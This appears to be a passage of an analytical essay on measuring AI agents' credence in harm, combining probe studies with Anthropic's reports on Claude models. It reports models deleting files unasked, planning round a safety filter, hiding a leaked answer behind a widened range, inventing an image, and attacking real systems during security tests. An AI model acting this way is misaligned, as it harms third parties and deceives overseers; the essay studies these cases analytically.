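The odds of a probability *q* are *q*/(1 − *q*), and the log odds are their logarithm. The number α*j* reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and β*j* reflects how sharply its choice depends on its credence. They required β*j* to be positive, so that a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. For instance, if α*j* is 2.2 and β*j* is 1, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 10%, and says yes about nine times in ten when *z* is 50%. To make *z* a probability and not just a score, they assumed that the model's stated probabilities would equal *z* on average.

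They estimated the αs and βs from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly orders two cases in which the model responded differently. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions, which is evidence against the idea that judgements and decisions drew on two different credences.

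In the best models, the numerical probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured as concordance above 0.5. So if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the probability alone would give more than 0.86. For these models and tasks, someone who wants to know the credence behind a choice can learn most of it by asking the model for a probability.

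Concordance depends only on order, so a model could score well and still act at the wrong credence. Smolin and Wilder therefore also calculated the credence at which each model switched from no to yes. Weaker models often switched at a different credence from the one in their instructions, and many needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed another way. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions, and framing had little effect on its decisions.

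However, these results don't cover the hospital agent's situation. Every one of the 16 prompts named the uncertain fact or event and asked the model to reason before it answered. In an access table, they would be 16 closely related conditions, all of which draw attention to the risk. An agent hours into a clean-up, told only to cut storage costs, is in a very different condition. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether their results extend beyond single decisions. They also did not compare the credence they inferred with probes or token probabilities.

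### Disagreements with token probabilities and probes

Studies that make those comparisons have found much weaker agreement. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Across eight tasks with fixed answer options, the question-by-question correlation between stated and token confidence averaged only 0.135. When they compared averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. The two measures can therefore appear to agree in summary figures but disagree on individual questions.

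The correlations were low partly because models trained to follow instructions often had token probabilities close to 1 and stated confidence near the top of the scale. When almost every answer gets a similar score, the differences that remain may be mostly noise. Two measures can therefore correlate weakly even when their values are close, such as 95% and 99%. In the hospital case, the measures are far apart on a single question, 2% against 60%, and we cannot tell from correlations how often gaps that wide occur.

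The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.086 that Ghosh and colleagues report between stated confidence and probe readings. Their probe agreed moderately well with the spread of repeated answers, but they had trained it to predict that spread.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) examined which kind of confidence affects what a model does. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. They measured "calibrated confidence" as the token probability of each chosen answer, rescaled to match how often the model was right on a separate set of questions. Separately, they asked the models to rate their confidence in words ("verbal confidence"). They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

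The two kinds of confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so each accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in the other. In all four models, each helped predict when the model would abstain, even after controlling for the other. If either had completely measured the acting credence, the other should have added nothing.

To find out where verbal and calibrated confidence came from, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence, in each case far more than the other confidence measure could explain. The researchers conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. This is a milder division than the one in Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, because two measures can disagree by picking up different aspects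 of one state, without the model having one body of information for answering and another for acting. The probes left 61% of the variance in verbal confidence unexplained, so they couldn't predict precisely what confidence the model would state on a particular question.

They also tested cause and effect with activation steering. They took the average difference between Gemma's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model worked on new ones. Without steering, the model abstained on 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 67%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

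This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that it is confidence. They sorted the questions into high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction they found may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, whatever the reason.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence, mostly in Gemma 3 27B, that models don't simply make up a number when asked for their confidence, even though stated confidence correlates poorly with token confidence. They traced stated confidence to the line break immediately after the model's answer. When they copied the activations at that point from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer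 had not changed. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer while it stated its confidence made little difference. The model seems to assess an answer as it finishes writing it, then retrieve that assessment when asked.

In the same study, six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence may reflect a separate judgement of how well the answer fits the question, so it can differ from token confidence and still be informative. Kumaran and colleagues could also read confidence from activations at other points in the text where steering had no effect on the model's output. Finding a signal at some point is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it there.

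Two studies of mostly small models report stronger divisions, but I think both support less than they seem to. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes distinguished problems with planted errors from clean ones almost perfectly, but barely predicted whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence was almost always close to 0 or 100%, with similar error rates at both ends. They call this knowing but not saying. However, two measures conflict in the relevant sense only if they are about the same claim, and "an earlier step is wrong" and "my final answer is wrong" are different claims. A model that registers the first may still recover and get the answer right.

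Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, before the model began work on it. The probes were right 70 to 75% of the time. Steering the model along the direction the probes had found did not change its solutions, and the researchers conclude that the model's belief about its chances does not control its reasoning. But becoming more confident about a sum does not make a person better at arithmetic, so we should expect this result even if the probes had found a real belief. A fairer test is whether steering changes when the model abstains, since a belief about its chances ought to affect whether it answers.

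### From confidence in an answer to credence in harm

Confidence in an answer can sometimes be converted into a credence in harm. Suppose someone asks the agent whether deleting the volume will destroy the only copy of any records. If it answers "no" with 98% confidence, its credence in the harm is 2%, and if it answers "yes" with 60% confidence, its credence is 60%. But this works only if someone asks about the harm. If the agent is just confident that deleting the volume is the next step in its plan, that confidence can't be converted, because the agent may have made the plan without considering the records.

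Any measure of credence in harm could also depend on the wording of the question, bunch together near one end of the scale, or detect words that merely accompany danger. Bunching may be a worse problem for harm, because most of an agent's actions are harmless and so most of its credences should be close to zero. The correlations between measures come from quiz questions and classification tasks, so we can't assume they hold for harm. We also don't know whether a model automatically assesses the consequences of a command, as Gemma seems to assess its answers to trivia questions. If it doesn't, there may be no credence in harm to measure until someone asks for one.

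Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, came closer to measuring awareness of harm in agents. They collected 328 records of simulated tasks in which an agent had done something risky. One of their examples is much like the hospital case: a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. They tested nine models on these records in three ways:

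| What the model had to do | How often it passed |
|---|---|
| Say whether the action was risky, from a short general description | More than 98% |
| Say whether the action was risky, from the full record of the task | 78% on average |
| Carry on with the task itself, from a point before the risky action | 13% on average |

This looks like a set of access conditions, in which the models could use their information about risk to answer a question but not to carry out a task. But the size of the drop is misleading. The first two tests contained only risky actions, so a model that called everything risky would have had a perfect score. To pass the third, a model had to get the highest safety rating from another language model acting as a judge. Tang and colleagues also built the tests from tasks in which agents had already gone wrong. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates are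 a poor guide to current agents. The study does show that a model can call an action risky when asked and still take that kind of action when carrying out a task itself. It leaves open whether the model was no longer tracking the risk by then or was giving it too little weight.

### Not believing and not caring

A single choice cannot settle that question. In the storage volume case, the expected utility of deleting was 5 − 100*p*, where *p* is the credence that the records will be lost and 100 is the value of the loss. If an agent values the loss at *L* instead, the expected utility is 5 − *pL*, so the agent should delete whenever *pL* is less than 5.

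| Credence that the records will be lost | Deleting is worthwhile if the agent values the loss at less than |
|---|---|
| 2% | 250 |
| 5% | 100 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 60% | 8.3 |
| 100% | 5 |

An observer can infer from the deletion only that the agent's credence multiplied by the value it places on the loss is below 5. The agent might have a credence of 2% and value the loss at 100, or have a credence of 60% and value the loss below 8.3. Even an agent that is certain of the loss will delete if it values the records at less than the 5 units it saves.

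Watching the agent make the same kind of choice with different savings would not help much. Suppose it deletes such volumes whenever the saving is more than 2 units, and not otherwise. Then *pL* must be 2, which fits a credence of 2% with a loss of 100, but also a credence of 60% with a loss of about 3.3.

The agent's failure to check what was on the volume first is almost equally good evidence of a 2% credence with a loss of 100 as of a 60% credence with a loss of 8. A reliable check would let the agent delete only if the records were safe, for an expected payoff of 5(1 − *p*), which is *p*(*L* − 5) more than it would expect from deleting blindly. That gain is 1.9 units in the first case and 1.8 in the second. If checking reduces the payoff by 1 unit, the agent should check in both cases, and if it reduces the payoff by 2, in neither.

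*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* faces a more general form of this problem. Its tests don't assume that a model has any particular values, but they do assume that it values a given outcome equally for every patient. Without that assumption, any pattern of choices could come from a model that had no beliefs about the patients and simply wanted to make each choice it made.

An observer could separate credence from concern by offering the agent a bet on whether the volume holds the only copy of the records. The most the agent should pay for the bet depends on its credence, not on how much it cares about patients, provided that the winnings are worth the same to it whether or not the volume holds the only copy. Smolin and Wilder's bets work this way, but stakes written into the instructions help only if the model adopts them. In the abstention study, GPT-4o did not reliably adopt them.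 Kumaran and colleagues told it to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold. Their fitted model implies that when GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it would abstain half the time even with a threshold of about 46%. An observer who assumed that it followed the instruction would have greatly underestimated its confidence.

Fragmentation makes the problem harder, because offering the agent a bet about the records prompts it to consider whether they are there. If the agent has one credence when asked about the records and another when working through a list of volumes, the bet will measure the first, but the observer would need the second to explain the deletion. The agent's values may also differ between conditions, so that it shows great concern for patient records in a test but gives them little weight during a clean-up.

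The results from Tang and colleagues fit both readings. When they added safety guidelines to the agents' instructions, the share of completely safe actions rose from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 16% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1. The guidelines may have reminded the agents of risks they already knew about, or made them give more weight to risks they already had in mind. To tell which, researchers would have to measure the agent's credence while it was acting, without asking it anything. Only probes and similar tools offer a way to do that.

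## Is an internal sign of danger a belief that harm is likely?

An AI agent can have an internal state about danger without believing that harm is likely. The most detailed evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's studies of its Claude models, which suggest that a model taking a destructive action often represents the action internally as risky or forbidden. The studies do not measure how likely the model thinks harm is.

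### Topic, suspicion and credence

Someone proofreading a leaflet about gas leaks is thinking about gas leaks but may have no opinion about whether there is one in the room. If they smell something odd and go to check the cooker, they suspect a leak. Suspicion prompts people to check, but it doesn't imply a particular credence, which is the probability they assign to a leak. They might check because they think a leak is likely, or because even a 2% chance of an explosion is too high to ignore.

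The probe that reads 60% in the storage volume case could be detecting any of the three. Researchers could narrow it down by running the same clean-up three times and changing the agent's evidence each time. In the first run, the agent has read a log showing that the hospital restored all the records from a backup yesterday. In the second, it knows nothing about backups. In the third, it has read a warning that every backup since March has failed. All three runs involve deletion and patient records, so a state that represents danger only as a topic should look much the same in each. A suspicion should disappear in the first run, because the log resolves it. A credence should be low in the first run, higher in the second and highest in the third.

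Engineers already have to deal with internal states that only track a topic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to a small group of organisations in April 2026, describes an automated search of training transcripts for internal signs of deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concerns. The search flagged transcripts in which a sign was unusually strong, but Anthropic then had to discard groups of them in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing a story in which a character invoked it.

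Even a state that responds to evidence may measure something other than the probability of harm. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is extremely dangerous, but the player will probably survive. Deleting the volume is a bad choice whenever the chance of losing the records is above 5%. An agent could therefore correctly represent the deletion as dangerous while having a credence of only 10% that it would destroy any records.

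### Four standards for the 60% reading

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief-like state are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each suggests an experiment on the hospital agent.

Accuracy is a matter of many deletions, not one. Suppose the hospital has ten similar volumes and six turn out to hold the only copy of some records. A probe that read 60% for all ten would match the overall rate of loss, but it would be no help in deciding which volumes to keep. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want credences to do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their real credence. One such rule is the Brier score. In its penalty form, a forecast of *x* costs (1 − *x*)² if the event happens and *x*² if it doesn't. The constant reading of 60% has an average penalty of

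(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

which is hardly better than the 0.25 for calling every deletion a coin toss. A probe that read 90% for the six dangerous volumes and 10% for the other four would have an average penalty of only 0.01.

An accurate probe may still detect the wrong thing. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones, using training statements that contained no negations. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60% of the time when the set included negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned to detect something that happened to accompany truth in the training examples.

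Coherence requires the reading to fit with readings for related claims. The deletion will destroy records for good only if no other copy exists, so a coherent credence in the loss can't be higher than the credence that there is no other copy. If the same probe reads 60% for the loss and 40% for there being no other copy, the two readings are incoherent. But passing this test proves little by itself, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a property such as "most Westerners believe this" can behave enough like truth to pass. Language models learn from human writing, so the hospital agent's state might represent whether a cautious engineer would call the deletion dangerous. That state could be accurate and fairly coherent without being the agent's own belief about the records.

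Herrmann and Levinstein require coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. Defenders of fragmented belief deny that every mind does. The hospital agent's two numbers are incoherent if we test them together, because a 60% chance of loss and a 98% chance of survival add up to more than 100%. On Elga and Rayo's theory, however, credences need to fit together only if they belong to the same condition. A fairer test would compare the 2% chance of loss with the agent's other statements and plans during the clean-up, and the 60% with its answers when someone asks about the records.

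Uniformity requires the same probe to work across different subjects. The evidence that models represent truth this uniformly is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark in which the pattern of activations that separated true from false statements differed even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They accept that a model might track truth with different patterns for different subjects, and that it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. A model with fragmented beliefs could well be like this. If the hospital probe fails on questions about geography, its readings about storage could still reflect beliefs, but researchers could not check the probe on easy geography questions and then trust it about deletions.

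Use is the hardest standard to test, because what a model does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that accurate beliefs help both a model that aims to deceive and one that aims to tell the truth, though the two will say different things. Researchers therefore can't reject the 60% reading as a belief just because the agent went ahead. They can change the activations so that the probe reads 2% and see whether the agent behaves differently. If it reasons in the same way, makes the same checks and deletes just as often, the state had no detectable effect on the clean-up. They should then repeat the experiment while someone is asking the agent about the risk. If lowering the reading changes the agent's answer but never its decision to delete, the state functions as a belief when the agent answers questions, but it is not the acting credence behind the deletion.

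### Why would the reading and the written figure differ?

In 2023 some researchers thought language models must be lying, because probes could find correct answers in their activations when their outputs were wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that explanation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models, very weak by current standards. It compared the probability a model gave each answer with the probability from a probe, and divided the disagreements into three kinds.

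They called a disagreement between the probe and the model "confabulation" when the model was confident and wrong but the probe was uncertain. They called it "deception" when both were confident and only the probe was right, though they stressed that they were not attributing any intention to the model. They called it "heterogeneity" when the probe did better on some questions and the model's answers did better on others.

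Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Probes were more accurate overall than the models' own answers, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, it was less than one percentage point on a set of general yes-or-no questions and more than 20 on CREAK, a set of factual assertions. A suitably weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and question set, so the model's own answers must have reflected some information that the probe missed.

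The probes also had an unfair advantage because they had been trained on many questions with correct answers and the models had not. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL similar training, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three question sets. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the models' own answers were right about half the time. That is no better than guessing, so their wrong answers are weak evidence of lying. The researchers also thought better prompts would probably have changed the results substantially.

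If the records turned out to be lost, this scheme would count the hospital case as confabulation, because the agent wrote that loss was very unlikely while the probe read 60%, which is close to complete uncertainty. The case would count as "deception" only if the probe had read something like 98%. This is a limit of the scheme when the question is about harm, because uncertainty about a harm can be enough to make a confident reassurance dishonest. Someone who is unsure whether a gun is loaded, for example, has a good reason not to fire it, and would mislead others by telling them it was almost certainly empty.

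*Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a later paper, defines deception more strictly, using a grading scheme that separates it from mistakes and from openly harmful behaviour. An agent that wrote 2% because it miscalculated would be making a mistake, and one that wrote 60% and deleted the volume anyway would be behaving harmfully without deceiving anyone. Hiding a known fact to make a recommendation look safer counts as deception, even if everything the agent says is true and nobody told it to mislead.

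Fragmentation is a further possibility. On this explanation the agent has a credence of 60% that guides it in some conditions and a credence of 2% that guides it in others, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone. The four explanations predict different things about the hospital agent:

| Explanation | What the 60% would be | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | An uncertain estimate that the agent fails to express | The agent writes very low figures for safe and dangerous volumes alike, whoever is reading and whatever the task |
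| Heterogeneity | An estimate that draws on different information from the written one | The probe is more accurate for some kinds of volume, and the written figures for others |
| Deception | A credence that the agent hides | The written figure rises when the agent has nothing to gain by misleading the reader, and its choices elsewhere fit 60% |
| Fragmentation | A credence that guides the agent only in some conditions | The written figure and the agent's choices both move towards 60% when the task raises the question of the records, whoever is reading |

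Deception and fragmentation are the hardest pair to separate, because in both cases the agent may give the higher figure when someone asks directly. Researchers could independently vary whether the agent expects anyone to object to the deletion and whether its task mentions what is on the volume. The first change should matter most if the agent is hiding its credence, and the second if its beliefs are fragmented. The experiment would work less well on an agent that always suspected someone was watching, since it would never have a reason to stop pretending.

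A direct question might also cause the agent to form a new credence rather than report an old one. To check, researchers could adapt the method that Kumaran and colleagues used on Gemma, copying activations from a safe clean-up into a dangerous one at a point before anyone asks about the records. If the agent's answer then fell below 60%, its original answer would have relied on information about the danger that it had before the question. If the answer stayed at 60%, the agent probably worked out the risk when asked.

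More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. As in Goel and colleagues' study, the two measures may also be about different claims. For example, the probe may detect that deletions of this kind are risky, while the agent is writing about this particular volume.

### Does a probe need behaviour to back it up?

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should not start their search for beliefs inside a model. They think a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. Their main alternative to belief is acceptance, the attitude Norby used to argue against the theory of fragments.

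An AI agent might treat every deletion as dangerous, as a precaution, while believing that most are safe. It might also do the reverse, and write a 2% chance of harm because its task was to clear space and it took for granted that the volumes on its list were disposable. States of both kinds could affect the agent's actions, appear across many subjects, and be fairly consistent with each other.

Friedman and Duede distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, from acceptances, which change with the practical stakes. In the hospital case, researchers could keep the evidence about backups fixed and replace the patient records with old canteen menus. The menus are worth much less but are no more likely to exist elsewhere. A credence that the volume holds the only copy should therefore stay at 60%, while a precaution should weaken because there is little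 to lose.

They raise a similar problem about fragmented beliefs. If each context can bring out a different belief, finding out what an agent believes requires observing it in many contexts, and they doubt that probes can do this. They suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the wording of requests, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

They also worry that researchers will read their own concepts into a model. Other researchers trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and used probes to look for a representation of the board. The results differed greatly depending on whether the probes looked for black and white pieces or for "my" pieces and "your" pieces. A probe for danger could likewise miss the distinction the model uses, which might be between commands that reviewers object to and commands that they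 let through.

Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience to show how observing behaviour can help. Some fish sense objects through weak electric fields that they produce. Scientists had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much more localised signals. When they tried localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

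These are good reasons to distrust a single probe reading but weaker reasons to distrust probes in general, because researchers can take readings in as many contexts as they like. The experiment with the canteen menus, for example, needs one reading before the stakes change and another after. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already requires evidence about behaviour as well as probe readings.

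Behaviour alone also can't show whether an agent that made a deletion doubted the harm or didn't care about it. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model that recommends job candidates might rely on race or gender but give respectable reasons that don't reveal this. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects an observer, which is a serious problem for a method that depends on observation. An internal state that researchers have already tied to behaviour in other settings might help reveal such a change.

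Still, one part of Herrmann and Levinstein's case for looking inside models has weakened. They argued that behaviour was a poor guide to a model's beliefs partly because models did no long-term planning and only produced text. Agents now spend hours on a task and make hundreds of choices with real tools, so there is far more behaviour to study. In the hospital case, the agent's behaviour across many other clean-ups could establish what the internal state means, and the reading could then show whether the agent was in that state when it deleted this volume.

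### Warning states during destructive actions

Anthropic combined both kinds of evidence in its study of Mythos Preview. It examined transcripts in which the model had taken destructive or overeager actions, such as deleting files without being asked, or changing a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong. The study used early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version behaved this way much less often.

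One of its tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The label "unsafe and risky code" is therefore the researchers' interpretation of a pattern, and the strength of a feature is not a probability.

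Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe in words what the activations at a single token represent. Verbalizers sometimes invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to an idea that recurs at several tokens. Its third tool was steering, which Kumaran and colleagues also tried on Gemma. Anthropic steered by adding or subtracting single features, as well as patterns for emotions and character traits.

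In one transcript, the model lacked a credential that it needed to finish a coding job and searched for one by increasingly intrusive means. A feature for security risks became active at the first of these steps and grew stronger as the search went on. The feature for unsafe and risky code peaked when the model proposed the most intrusive step, and the verbalizer described the plan as risky. Anthropic concluded that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. Features for persisting after failure were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to do what the user wanted outweighed its assessment of the risk. If so, the model judged the danger but gave it too little weight.

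In another transcript, a safety filter blocked part of a script, and the model agreed that the filter was right but then planned a way round it. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its new plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting round a check rather than a judgement that doing so was wrong.

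Steering provides the best evidence about what these features do. In the transcript about the missing credential, Anthropic strengthened the feature for unsafe and risky code. The model then searched less, often because it described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. It also searched less when Anthropic weakened the feature, but in that case it didn't seem to consider the intrusive search at all and tried to do the job by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderately strengthening a feature of this kind made the bad action more common, and refusals predominated only at higher strengths.

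The feature did not behave as a credence in harm should. The expected utility of deleting the volume is 5 − 100*p*, which falls as *p* rises. If the agent's values stay the same, raising its credence in the loss should never make it more willing to delete, and lowering it should never make it less willing. But weakening the feature made the model less likely to do the dangerous thing, and in other settings strengthening such features made a bad action more likely.

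Anthropic explains this by saying that these features both represent the idea of the forbidden action and carry a negative association. A small increase mostly strengthens the idea, which can make the model more likely to act on it. A large increase makes the negative association strong enough to trigger a refusal. In support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion patterns most similar to the feature for unsafe code were all unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity was slight, at about 0.13 on a scale where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

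On this account, the feature partly represents danger as a topic and partly acts as an alarm. The activations may still contain a credence somewhere else. Steering is also crude because it adds the same pattern at every token, including those where the model is reading its instructions, so its effects may differ from those of the model changing its mind about one command. But the experiment shows that researchers can't treat the strength of a danger feature as a measure of how likely the model thinks harm is.

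Anthropic then cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue many times from that point, to see what made such actions more or less likely. The model was generally less likely to do damage if it first wrote out its reasoning, apparently because this drew its attention to the risks. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it reason less and do more damage. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards a "cautious" or "perfectionist" character, had the opposite effect. Without steering, activations before a destructive action tended to be higher on the pleasant emotions and lower on the unpleasant ones and on the careful character traits.

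These results fit two explanations. Reasoning may be an access condition, meaning that the model has information about the risk all along but uses it only when it reasons. Or the model may work out the risk for the first time while reasoning. In the credential transcript, features for risk were active during the search, which somewhat favours the first explanation. But a feature that represents a kind of action as risky carries less information than a judgement about what this action will do to this system, and the model may have needed to reason to reach that judgement.

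The strongest signs of awareness come from rare cases in which early versions of the model hid what they had done. In one, the model had orders not to look at certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It ran too broad a search and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it saw the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked number with a wider margin of error than it needed, reasoning in writing that the range should not look implausibly narrow.

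Here the internal state changed when the facts changed, and the model's next choice makes sense only if it was using the information. That is much better evidence of a belief than an active feature alone. But the belief was that it had seen something it should not have seen and that others might notice, not that anyone would come to harm.

### From "unsafe" to "transgressive"

Two months later, in June, Anthropic used stronger language in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. Anthropic was more cautious in the list of key findings, where it claimed such awareness only "in some cases". In a later revision, Anthropic (2026) recorded a correction to another statement in the same summary, which had described the model's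 alignment risk (the risk from its acting against its developers' intentions) as "low" when the detailed section had "very low".

The detailed findings support the cautious version. In one test, the model had instructions not to use the internet directly. It tried to get round a filter and described this as a simple check of the connection, while the verbalizer described the same step as a deliberate trick. In another, a user asked about a missing image. The model described the image in detail, while the verbalizer repeatedly described the model as making things up.

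Anthropic warns against taking such descriptions as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. By themselves, they show that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is reasoning about the idea or acting on it, so a verbalizer can find a topic without finding a belief. The missing image is still a fairly persuasive case, because there was no image and the model's description must have come from something else. It is uncertain whether the model recognised this at the time in a way that could have made it stop.

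The change in wording from April to June doesn't show that the newer model was more aware of what it was doing, because Anthropic had also changed its methods. For Mythos 5, it ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training and had an AI investigator search suspicious transcripts for places where the model's internal state didn't match its stated reasoning. This search finds striking examples but can't measure what share of destructive actions involve awareness. The investigator was also a Claude model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, argues that evaluators from the same family of models may agree because they share assumptions. That objection applies here if the investigator interprets ambiguous activations the same way another Claude model would.

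Anthropic's later system cards add little evidence on this question. In July 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Studies of the activations of Mythos 5.1, a later model, again found cases in which it seemed to know that it was inventing something. For that generation, Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour rose from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not new findings about what models believe.

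A model can also be aware that an action is "transgressive" without being aware of it as "harmful". Someone who walks across a lawn despite a sign forbidding it knows that they are breaking a rule, but may be quite sure that the grass will be fine. Similarly, the hospital agent might know that it needs approval before deleting a volume, and represent its command as a violation, but have a credence of only 2% that any records will be lost. Such rules often exist because deletions are dangerous, so knowing the rule gives the agent a reason to suspect harm. To find out whether it drew that conclusion, researchers would need to test whether its internal state changes with the evidence about backups, or only with whether it has permission.

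## What did the measures show when models attacked real systems during tests?

In 2026, several Claude models reached the real internet during security tests and harmed outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a sealed simulation, and it later tried to find out what they had taken to be real. It used most of the methods described so far on Claude Mythos 5, and the results conflict. Even the model's answers to direct questions depended on when and how Anthropic asked. Fragmented belief is one of four explanations that each fit part of the evidence.

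### A claim about belief, made and withdrawn

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. They weren't told which systems were off limits.

Anthropic first described the incidents on 30 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed them mainly to the models' false belief that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this belief arguably reasonable given the instructions, and the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The press repeated the claim about belief as fact. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)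 that Mythos 5 acted in the belief that it was part of a simulation.

A separate incident occurred that summer when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own tests of Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

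On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its claim. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on the models' habit of calling the internet a simulation in their chains of thought. Anthropic now thought it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its new diagnosis was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness. It used "recklessness" more loosely than the law does, to mean a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm.

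There were grounds for doubt in July too. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that if this were the real internet, its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack. Anthropic reported at the time that the model then argued itself out of this worry. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the computers' date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged, although the date was correct.

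The September assessment is limited because Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on language models to classify thousands of answers and passages of reasoning. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they worked only from the risk report and did not investigate the incidents.

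### Eight readings of one model

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run. At about action 70, it settled on a plan to publish harmful software, and at about action 1,400 it carried out the plan. The table shows Anthropic's findings. A tool output is the text an agent gets back when it runs a command or opens a web page.

| What Anthropic did | What it found |
|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning during the run | The model treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of actions, treated it as simulated in 72%, and ignored the question in 27% |
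| Showed each tool output by itself to a fresh copy | The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems |
| Paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems | Up to about 88% of answers acknowledged this soon after the model settled on its plan, and almost none did by the time it published |
| Described the question as a private note that the operators would not read | Acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
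| Asked why the model was going ahead, after it had admitted some risk | It retreated from the admission in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in 7% |
| Replayed the moment before it settled on its plan, with added signs that the internet was real | Its reasoning said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but its conduct did not change |
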